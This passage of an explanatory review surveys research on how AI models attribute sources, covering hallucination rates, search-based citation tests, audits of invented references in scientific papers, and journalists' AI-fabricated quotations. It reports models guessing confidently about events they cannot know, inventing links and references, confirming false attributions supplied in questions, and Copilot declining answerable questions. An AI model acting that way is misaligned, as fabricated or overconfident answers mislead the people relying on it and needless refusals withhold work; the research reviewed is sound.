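Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, found that models omitted sources even more often in answers about the news. The McGill University researchers wrote a question from each of 2,267 prominent Canadian stories, in English and French, from January 2024 to February 2026. On 27 and 28 February 2026, they put the questions to eight models without search. The models were a cheap one and a flagship from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

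For stories from before a model's training cutoff (the date its training text ends), 74 per cent of the answers showed at least partial knowledge. Of those, 92 per cent gave no source, not even a phrase such as "Canadian media reported". A language model coded the answers, and a second model from another company agreed closely with it about citations.

Across all the answers about these older stories, including those that showed no knowledge, the share without a source was lower, at 82 per cent. Subtracting the answers that showed knowledge implies that models mentioned a news outlet nearly half the time when they knew nothing about a story. Most of these mentions were suggestions to look elsewhere, and 71 per cent of the suggestions came from the two Claude models. Grok, xAI's assistant, gave 95 per cent of the answers that named an outlet as their source.

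Bridgman and Owen rightly treat the missing credit as a loss to newsrooms, but the 92 per cent is harder to interpret as a measure of honesty. They chose stories that many outlets had covered, and a model answering from memory has no record of which article a fact came from. A model that named an outlet every time would please publishers, but it would often be guessing. It could honestly say that it was answering from training and could not identify the article, then suggest where to look.

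Search removes this difficulty, because the model then has a page to credit. In a separate test, Bridgman and Owen turned search on and asked the four cheap models about 140 articles from February 2026. When the question was general and didn't ask for sources, the models linked to a Canadian news site in 52 per cent of their answers, but each named the outlet that published the article in only 1 to 16 per cent. When the question named the outlet and ended with "Please cite your sources", these rates rose to 74 per cent for Grok, 86 for ChatGPT, 95 for Gemini and 97 for Claude.

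The request for sources does not fully explain this sharp change. A question about "the Toronto Star's recent reporting" already contains the source's name, so the model only has to repeat it. These rates also cannot be compared with the 92 per cent, which comes from models that could not search.

### Answering about events a model cannot know

Some of the stories in the audit happened after a model's training had ended, so without search the honest answer was "I don't know". GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's cheap model, still gave a substantial answer to 72 per cent of the questions about such stories, and 69 per cent of those answers were inaccurate. When asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began with a burst water main, it described flash floods and overwhelmed storm drains. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, gave a substantial answer to 24 per cent of such questions, and Claude Haiku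 4.5 to only 7 per cent.

The same model, GPT-5-mini, declined 63 per cent of the SimpleQA questions in the study by Kalai and colleagues. The contrast with the audit may be partly due to how the questions were worded. A SimpleQA question asks for one fact, whereas the audit's questions described an event and asked what had happened, which gave the model material for a plausible story. People who ask where a quotation comes from supply similar material, since its words suggest a period, a subject and a type of speaker.

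### How often current models guess

The newest figures on guessing come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer, without search, difficult questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

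The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which it calculates as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to get right. It doesn't measure how many such questions there are. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and has a rate of 50 per cent, it answers half of the remaining 40 wrongly, which makes 20 wrong answers.

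Artificial Analysis published these four rates. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026), and the rates for the two Gemini models are on the test's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
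| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. "High" was the top setting available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But each developer defines its own settings, so "high" on a Google model and "max" on an OpenAI model may not mean the same amount of reasoning.

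A low rate does not mean that a model knows more. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It was 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Writing *s* for the net score and *h* for the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of correct answers is

(*s* + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

This gives about 65 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 59 per cent for Carbon. Opus 5.5 must then have answered about 17 per cent of all the questions incorrectly, and Carbon about 5 per cent. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers, but about one in five of its definite answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon. Carbon would therefore be safer for someone who doesn't plan to check every answer, though someone who does might prefer Opus 5.5.

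Models have improved considerably on this test. In November 2025 only three of 36 had a net score above zero, which is the score for abstaining from every question, and the best score was 4.8. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy, so the later figure of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models got worse. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, while the original had 6,000.

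The test's designers wanted questions about subjects rather than particular texts, so they excluded details like publishing information and page numbers, except in fields such as law where the text itself matters. This is an important gap for source-finding, because a model's willingness to guess the answer to a medical question may not match its willingness to guess who wrote a sentence. Nobody has yet published AttriBench results for the models in the table. Running them on it with and without permission to abstain would show whether Gemini's restraint extends to quotations.

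## How well do assistants find a source when they can search?

An assistant that can search the web can look up a passage's words instead of having to remember who wrote them. In November 2024 and March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published what seem to be the first direct tests of how well this works.

### Tracing passages from the news

The Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's then-new search feature could identify the sources of 200 passages, one from each of 200 articles, with ten articles from each of twenty publishers. The test used only passages for which Google or Bing listed the source article in the top three results. ChatGPT gave a partly or wholly wrong answer 153 times and expressed doubt only seven times.

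ChatGPT credited a passage from a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* of 19 November to a *Time* article published ten days earlier. For a passage from a *New York Times* article about an endangered whale, it linked to DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole article.

OpenAI called the test "atypical" and said that it could not easily address the errors without the data, which the Tow Center had not shared before publication. The test still suits source-finding well, because pasting a news passage into ChatGPT to learn where it comes from is much like tracing a quotation, even if most people probably don't do it.

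The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from March 2025, extended the test to eight tools: ChatGPT, Perplexity and its paid version, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, and two versions of Grok. The researchers gave each tool 200 passages whose source appeared in the top three results of a Google search, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They marked an answer fully correct only if the article, publisher and link were all right.

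The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries. Error rates ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer. The paid tools got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

Grok 3 found the right article more often than its 94 per cent error rate suggests. It often named the right article but made up the link, which was enough for the answer to count as wrong.

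Copilot declined more questions than it answered. None of the twenty publishers blocked its crawler, the program that collects web pages for a search engine, and an ordinary search could find every passage. Copilot therefore avoided many false attributions by declining questions it should have been able to answer.

Crawler blocks explain the results poorly, although some publishers did block other tools, and a tool that cannot open an article may be unable to identify it. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the ninety passages from publishers that had blocked it. Gemini gave only one fully correct answer, even though ten of the twenty publishers allowed its crawler. A blocked tool could also have said that it had not found the article.

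The researchers ran each query once, though answers can change when a query is repeated. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT first credited a *Washington Post* passage to the *New York Times*, then identified it correctly when asked again. A single answer is therefore unreliable evidence, but this variation matters less for the total across 200 answers. A more serious limit is that the passages were recent and easy to find, so the test can't show how well a tool would trace a garbled quotation or a passage from an old newspaper.

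Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests. Two web searches found no later repeat of the Tow Center's test, but they did not cover the latest news, so one may exist. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) discusses a test by *Wired* in which some chatbots gave very inaccurate answers about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. That test measured whether chatbots could answer questions about breaking news, rather than whether they could find a source.

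### Finding the paper behind a citation

Researchers have tested source-finding more often on scientific papers. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) took passages from machine-learning papers, removed one citation from each, and asked for the title of the cited paper. A suitable passage might mention a database of 10,297 conference papers but not who assembled it.

They chose the passages by hand because older test sets were poor. They examined 50 passages from each of four such sets and found that, on average, only 21 per cent were fair questions. Many of the rest could have referred to several papers or contained too little information to identify one. Others named the authors or the method, which gave the answer away.

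Press and colleagues also removed 124 passages whose source GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, could name from memory, which left 130. They then built a search agent, CiteAgent, in which a language model could give three commands:

- **Search** sends a query to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and returns the top ten results with their abstracts. The software removes the paper that the passage came from and anything published after it.
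- **Read** returns the full text of a paper, if a free copy is available.
- **Select** gives a paper as the answer and ends the run.

The model explained its reasoning before each command and could search again after reading. With GPT-4o, CiteAgent found the right paper for 35.3 per cent of the passages. Twenty human experts found the right paper for 69.7 per cent. They had at most two minutes for each passage and took 38 seconds on average.

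Press and colleagues examined 50 of CiteAgent's failures. In half of them, it misunderstood the passage and searched for the wrong thing. In another 32 per cent, it searched for the right thing but chose a paper that only roughly matched. In the remaining 18 per cent, it found a paper that discussed the right one but selected that paper instead of following the reference, as when a person credits a quotation to a book that quotes it.

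CiteME doesn't measure honesty, because CiteAgent had no way to abstain. After 14 actions, the software prompted the model to select a paper, even if none of the papers it had found fitted the passage.

Scores have risen a good deal since then:

| System | Model | Right paper |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAgent | GPT-4o | 35.3% |
| CiteAgent | o1-preview | 61.3% |
| CiteGuard | GPT-4o | 45.1% |
| CiteGuard | DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% |
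| Human experts | | 69.7% |

Some of this rise may come from memory. OpenAI's o1-preview named 38.7 per cent of the papers without searching, because Press and colleagues had filtered out only the papers GPT-4o could name from memory.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *CiteGuard* that an improved agent scored 68.1 per cent on CiteME, the highest score found. CiteGuard can search inside the text of papers, which helps when the relevant detail is missing from the title and abstract. It can also ask for the sentences around the passage, whereas the human experts saw only the passage. This advantage was probably small, since removing that command lowered CiteGuard's accuracy by only about two points.

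Even so, CiteGuard has not matched a careful researcher. The experts had two minutes. When a second group tried the same passages, at least one of the two experts who saw each passage found the right paper 93 per cent of the time.

Sometimes more than one paper can support a passage. Choi and colleagues asked annotators whether CiteGuard's other suggestions supported the passage at least as well as the original citation. Counting the approved suggestions as correct raised the Kimi-K2 model's score from 59.7 to 71.6 per cent. This scoring is reasonable for a writer who needs a citation, but not for someone who wants to know which paper the author used.

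### Never finding the paper, or choosing another

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from the same group, distinguishes two ways of failing. It used 299 passages from computer science papers published in 2025 and allowed each model five actions. The best model tested, Google's openly available Gemma 4 31B, found 72.0 per cent of the missing papers.

The passages in this test are different from CiteME's and probably easier, so the result is not a new CiteME record. The researchers kept a passage only if a simple search built from its words could bring up the right paper among the top 20 results. Searching for a passage's first eight meaningful words and accepting the top result, without a language model, found the right paper 35.5 per cent of the time.

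For each model, the share of right answers is the share of passages for which the right paper appeared in the search results, multiplied by the share of those for which the model chose it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini this gives

0.709 × 0.898 ≈ 0.637.

For 29.1 per cent of the passages, the right paper never appeared in the search results. For another 7.2 per cent, it appeared but the model chose a different paper. So in about four in five of its failures, the model never had the right paper to choose from.

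In those cases the honest answer would have been "I found none". Choi and colleagues also trained a small model for this task, rewarding it with 1 for the right paper and 0 for anything else. The model cannot invent a paper because it can select only from its search results, but this reward favours guessing, just as right-or-wrong test scores do.

### Right answers from somebody else's article

Assistants are now much better at answering questions about the news than the Tow Center's results might suggest. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with search over fourteen days in February 2026. Each day, software wrote 25 questions from that day's BBC articles in each of six languages, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

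The questions asked for details such as a figure, a name or a place, and offered five possible answers. Suzgun and colleagues also asked the models to cite any sources they used. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, adds how often each model linked to the BBC:

| Model | Right answers | Answers with any link | Answers with a BBC link |
|---|---|---|---|
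| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

The multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. When Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the five options on one day in April, accuracy fell from 87 per cent with the options to about 71 per cent without them.

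Models that cited sources more often were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5 almost always gave a link but ranked fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and ranked third. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, these results don't support treating a link as evidence that an answer is right.

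The last column of the table counts links to any BBC page, so the models cited the original article at most that often. On average, less than 7 per cent of answers included a BBC link. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because many of the Gemini models' links were redirects that the researchers could not resolve automatically.

This does not show that the models were bad at finding the originals, because the BBC tells many AI crawlers to stay away and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this. A company that complies will link to the BBC less often, however good its search is. The models could also answer correctly from another outlet's report, and the test rightly gave them credit for that, but someone who wanted the original would still have to find it.

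Substitute sources also led to errors. One question was about an article from the BBC's Hindi service, which said that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. One model instead found an English industry website that gave 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10.

Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors with the help of three language models, and 32.7 per cent were of this kind. In another 38.8 per cent, the model being tested found nothing useful. It misread the right source in only 3.3 per cent. As in the tests with scientific papers, most failures happened because the model did not retrieve the right text.

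Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the models cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their queries from the United States, which may have favoured English results.

### When the question contains a mistake

People who want to trace a quotation often start with a wrong name or date. Suzgun and colleagues tested a similar problem by changing one detail in questions about American and Canadian news. For example, a BBC article reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53 per cent of the policies in the Project 2025 plan. The altered question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had given. A model that looked only for the number would choose 53 per cent and confirm a misattribution.

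These questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". On the unaltered questions, the four models in this part of the study had been right 88 to 96 per cent of the time. On 100 altered questions each, they did much worse:

| Model | Right answers | False detail noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

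GPT-5 did little better than random guessing, which would get about 17 per cent right. Claude usually identified the false detail but often chose a wrong answer anyway. A reader who sees only the final answer would not know that Claude had identified it.

Grok's lead is harder to interpret because Suzgun and colleagues describe a right answer in one place as rejecting the false detail or recovering the true facts, and in another as abstaining. They credit Grok's search with often finding the correct information. But if only abstaining counted, Grok may have scored well by choosing the sixth option whenever it found no exact match.

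The scores show that a model can answer ordinary questions very well and still accept a false attribution when the user supplies it. They do not show how often ordinary mistakes mislead these models, because the questions were all in English and a language model designed the false details to be subtle.

### Working links and weak support

While the news study scored the answers, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether the cited pages supported them. It tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports with links. Software extracted each sentence with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

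The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave links that worked at least 94 per cent of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80 per cent of the time. The linked pages supported the facts between 39 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A reader who skims a linked page will usually be reassured, even when the page does not contain the fact.

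The method may understate the support scores. If several sentences came before a citation, the software treated the citation as covering them all, even if it applied only to the last one. The software also cut each page to 5,000 characters for the relevance check. If it used the same shortened text to check the facts, it would have missed any evidence further down the page. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a modest check for 14 models.

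It is also unclear how many questions each model answered. The test drew on 130 research questions, but several of the reported success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, are impossible with 130 attempts. They are possible with 30, so some models may have answered far fewer than 130 questions.

*DeepTRACE*, an audit of search engines and research agents including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, found a similar range, with citation accuracy between 40 and 80 per cent. It also used a language model as judge, but the researchers had checked how well the model agreed with human raters.

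When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts that were supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links were almost as good as before.

The researchers suggest that models lose track of which page contained which fact when they have to combine too many pages. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. Longer searches may also have led the models to write more detailed sentences, which are harder to support. In either case, running many searches does not guarantee that an assistant will attribute its claims correctly.

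### Questions with no answer

A good test of honesty includes questions that the assistant should decline. For *Attribute or Abstain* (November 2026), Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed wrote 150 queries about companies in six African countries. Sixty-six of the queries were about a named company, and 24 of the names were fictitious. The team had checked that a web search found no matching company.

One study compared three systems that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first searched a fixed collection of web pages, and the second fetched the top five results of a live web search. Both instructed the model to give a source for every fact and to leave a field empty if no source stated the answer. The third was Konexium, a business research product that plans its own searches in several steps and is designed to check what it finds.

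The two simple systems left every field empty for all 24 fictitious companies, but they did not always abstain. For real companies, the system using live search gave supported answers for 78 per cent of the available facts, and the one using a fixed collection did so for 63 per cent. The cited pages supported about 98 per cent of their claims.

Konexium answered none of the queries about named companies correctly. On 45 of the 66 queries it started no research, which looked like caution in the scores but happened because it could not handle the request. It researched only five of the fictitious names, and for all five it reported real companies unrelated to the question.

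The perfect record of the simple systems is encouraging, but 24 names is a small sample. A system that invented facts for 12 per cent of fictitious companies would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 24. Questions about invented companies are also easier to decline than questions about false quotations. A search for an invented company finds few matches, whereas a remark that Einstein never made may appear under his name on hundreds of websites.

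A language model judged whether the pages supported the claims, but a human check did not validate its judgments. Two annotators labelled 102 claims and agreed with the model on 76, which was no better than chance given how often they chose one label. In most of the disagreements, the annotators had accepted a page that supported a fact about the wrong company, against the written rules. They also accepted a dead page as support.

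On the human-labelled sample, this choice raised the share of Konexium's claims counted as supported from 50 to 97 per cent. Tracing a quotation raises the same problem when a page accurately quotes a different person with the same name. A test that checks only whether the page supports the sentence will miss the mistaken identity.

Gibba founded Konexium, so he had an interest in the result, but his own product did worst. Gibba and colleagues tested only one multi-step agent and one model, so they rightly treat their finding about such agents as a hypothesis.

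### What has improved and what has not

Dead links and invented papers seem to have become less common when assistants search. Gemini and Grok 3 gave fabricated or broken links in more than half of their answers to the Tow Center, while the leading models in Onweller's test rarely did. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that five research agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cited no invented papers. These tests used different tasks, so we can't use them to measure the size of the improvement.

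The same study found that agents still had trouble locating the right papers. The researchers asked them to find the original research behind a reference dataset on calcium binding. Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7 per cent of the papers on average and GPT-5.5 found 38.9 per cent. More than a third of the papers the agents cited were not freely available, which makes their contents hard for a model to check.

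Models also get small details wrong after they have the right paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), three leading models with search wrote reference entries for 931 papers. They got 83.6 per cent of fields, such as the year or the authors, right, but only 50.9 per cent of entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. This gap suggests that the models still relied partly on memory, even though they could search.

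Models can decline a question when the instructions allow it and the search clearly finds nothing, as they did when asked about fictitious companies. There is less evidence that they decline when the search finds a near match, such as a paper on the same subject or a rally with the right speaker. Results from the altered news questions suggest that this is still difficult, though newer models have since replaced the four tested.

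The high scores on news questions don't show how well today's assistants trace a passage, because a model can answer a question using any page that reports the fact. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 90 per cent right without linking to the BBC once. Tracing a passage requires finding the page where the words first appeared and distinguishing it from later copies. The Tow Center used passages from articles whose origin was already known, so testing current models on a new set of such passages would measure this ability directly.

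## What happens when false attributions enter the record?

Once someone publishes a false attribution, other people can cite it and mistake one another's copies for confirmation. Assistants with search now seem to cite fewer papers that don't exist, but scholars have already published many references that language models invented. In May 2026, two research groups reported how many they had found in the scientific literature.

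### Two counts of invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (versions posted before peer review). Software looked up each reference's title in two large databases. A language model then set aside references to non-academic sources and cleaned up titles that the software had misread, and the software searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

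A real paper can be missing from all of these, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any single reference as invented. They measured the share of untraceable titles before language models came into wide use, when it was fairly steady, and counted only the rise above that level. In simplified form, the estimate is

invented references ≈ (untraceable share now − untraceable share before) × number of references.

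By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. That is about 12,700 invented references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. Assuming that the trends continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for the whole of 2025, though a projection of this kind is not precise to the last few digits.

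Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the other audit, which appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints much of it. The team checked 97.1 million references from 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Each reference carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives to each article. Software compared the title in the reference with the title of the article with that number. When the titles differed, further software, including the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, filtered out misprints and abbreviated titles. The team counted a remaining reference as fabricated if none of four databases had a record of its title.

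Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Nobody confirmed every one, but three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91 per cent, so a few hundred of the 4,046 are probably not fabrications. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February.

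### Why one total is 36 times the other

Zhao's team included three preprint archives that Topaz's team left out, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, and the papers in its audit had about 39 checked references each. That gives

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 1.3 fabricated references per 10,000.

Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central was 27 per 10,000, so the two results differ by a factor of about twenty even within the same archive.

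The PubMed identifiers probably account for most of this. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so an invented reference could enter Topaz's audit only if it carried another article's identifier. The team excluded 23 per cent of references, including any invented ones without an identifier. The filters may have removed other fabrications, and Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not estimate how many its system missed.

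Zhao's method attributes the whole rise in untraceable titles to language models, so anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022 would inflate the estimate. Zhao and colleagues still regard their figure as a lower bound, because they looked only for titles that don't exist and were lenient about spelling and formatting.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues note that both audits give broad estimates that can't be attributed to language models without careful checking by hand. They did such a check on a smaller scale, using software to narrow 113,588 references in computing education papers to 464 doubtful ones and then searching for each. They counted a reference as invented only if it contained demonstrably false details. At the field's main conference they found 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The 17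 appeared in 2.3 per cent of the 2026 papers, a much higher share than Topaz's team found in biomedicine.

In the large audits, the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about when one would expect chatbot-assisted papers to appear. Zhao and colleagues also found more invented references in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Most affected papers had only a few, which suggests that a small number of fraudulent papers does not account for the total. Topaz's team could not determine the cause of its cases but noted patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 18 of the 30 references checked in one cancer journal paper were invented.

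Invented references are still much rarer than ordinary mistakes. Even Zhao's 0.27 per cent is about one-sixtieth of the 16.9 per cent quotation error rate that Baethge and Jergas estimated for medical articles. The rise may also have ended. Neither audit covers papers published after February 2026, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a news round-up from 28 November, had the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

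### How they get past authors and editors

In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain by two Israeli researchers, nine months after publishing it. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), they had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers and asked for formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the article could not be traced. An ordinary program could have looked up each identifier without inventing anything. The researchers did not check Copilot's output before submitting the article.

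Even a careful author can miss an invented reference. In an interview in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz says he began his audit after he nearly published one himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references, but the journal's editor questioned one of them. The chatbot had added it during the editing, and he had missed it when checking.

Editors rarely catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3 per cent of those references were still there. If some were real papers missing from the databases, journals had no reason to remove them, so the survival rate for invented references may be somewhat lower. ArXiv's moderators, who do not set out to check reference lists, rejected manuscripts with a high rate of invented references more often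 than others, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references still got through.

Corrections are rarer still. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Credit for papers nobody wrote

Zhao and colleagues found that names in invented references on arXiv were 22.2 per cent less likely than names in real references to match an existing researcher. The researchers who did match had 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than those credited in real references from the same month and field. They were also more likely to have male names, by 6.4 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 7.6 per cent, which implies that about 91 per cent had male names, compared with about 84 per cent in real references. Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive.

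This resembles Churchillian drift. In both cases a well-known name looks plausible beside the words, so people feel no need to check it. The guesses in AttriBench may have leaned towards White men for the same reason. The process is much faster with a model, which can credit an established professor with a nonexistent paper in its first answer. The joke about poisoned coffee was retold for fifty years before anyone credited it to Churchill.

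A misattributed quotation takes credit from the person who coined it, while an imaginary paper has no true author, although it may take the place of a real paper that deserved the citation. Imaginary papers are also less strongly drawn to famous names than misattributed quotations are. A researcher with 68.8 per cent more publications than average is productive, but not necessarily famous.

Zhao and colleagues found the same preference for prominent authors among the genuine references in papers that also contained invented ones. They suggest that models also favor famous authors when recommending real work. But the papers with invented references tended to come from less experienced authors, who may cite well-known names more often with or without a chatbot. The comparison papers were matched on date, field and length of reference list, but not on the authors' experience.

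Most people credited with a nonexistent paper will never find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception, in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to tell the scholar Sarah Richardson that an invented citation involved her work.

### Two cases of invented quotations

Nobody has counted invented quotations in journalism and books on this scale, but two cases from 2026 show how such errors come to light.

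Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and ran the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. He then became the company's fellow for journalism and society and wrote a newsletter about the profession. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, read Vandermeersch's write-up of an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), suspected that AI had supplied some of it, and contacted the magazine. One of the people quoted, who wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), searched for any occasion on which she had said the words and found none. Google's AI summary directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject.

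Van den Bos found invented quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts. For an investigation published in March, *NRC* reporters looked for the quotations in the articles and studies Vandermeersch had named and did not find them, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*. Seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

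Vandermeersch said he had asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise long reports and had trusted the summaries. In The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*, he says he had "fallen into the trap of hallucinations". He also said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR's writer objected that there was no remark of hers to paraphrase, because she had never said anything like it. Vandermeersch had found AI-generated quotations in two of his articles the year before and had not corrected them.

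Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about what AI does to truth, came out in May 2026. Reporters from *The New York Times* reviewed parts of it and asked the people quoted in it whether the words were theirs. Their article, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, reports more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations. Rosenbaum accepted responsibility and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research, writing and editing. The newspaper does not explain what first made it suspicious.

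The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words that Rosenbaum attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations credited to her book "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of his quotation but not the second.

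Asking the supposed speaker settled most of these cases, but it would not have been enough for Broussard's quotation, because she had said it. That error can be found only by checking the cited book. McIntyre found the invented half "concordant" with his work, so a reader who knew his books well might have accepted it. The quotations attributed to Barrett were easier for an expert to reject because they contradicted her views on emotions. When an author is dead, a tracer can check only the texts.

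### When many pages have one source

A false statement becomes harder to expose after others have copied it. In 2008 an American student added a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as its source. A reader who checked the citation would have found a newspaper that seemed to confirm the name but had taken it from Wikipedia.

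The aardvark case is an example of circular reporting, and Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) list it in *LaunderBench* among twenty documented cases of copied errors. For ten of the others, they found the version of the Wikipedia article in which the claim first appeared, without a source. Every page that repeated the claim came later. In six of the ten cases, Wikipedia later cited pages that had copied from it. One of the original edits included a note asking for a citation, which the copies left out.

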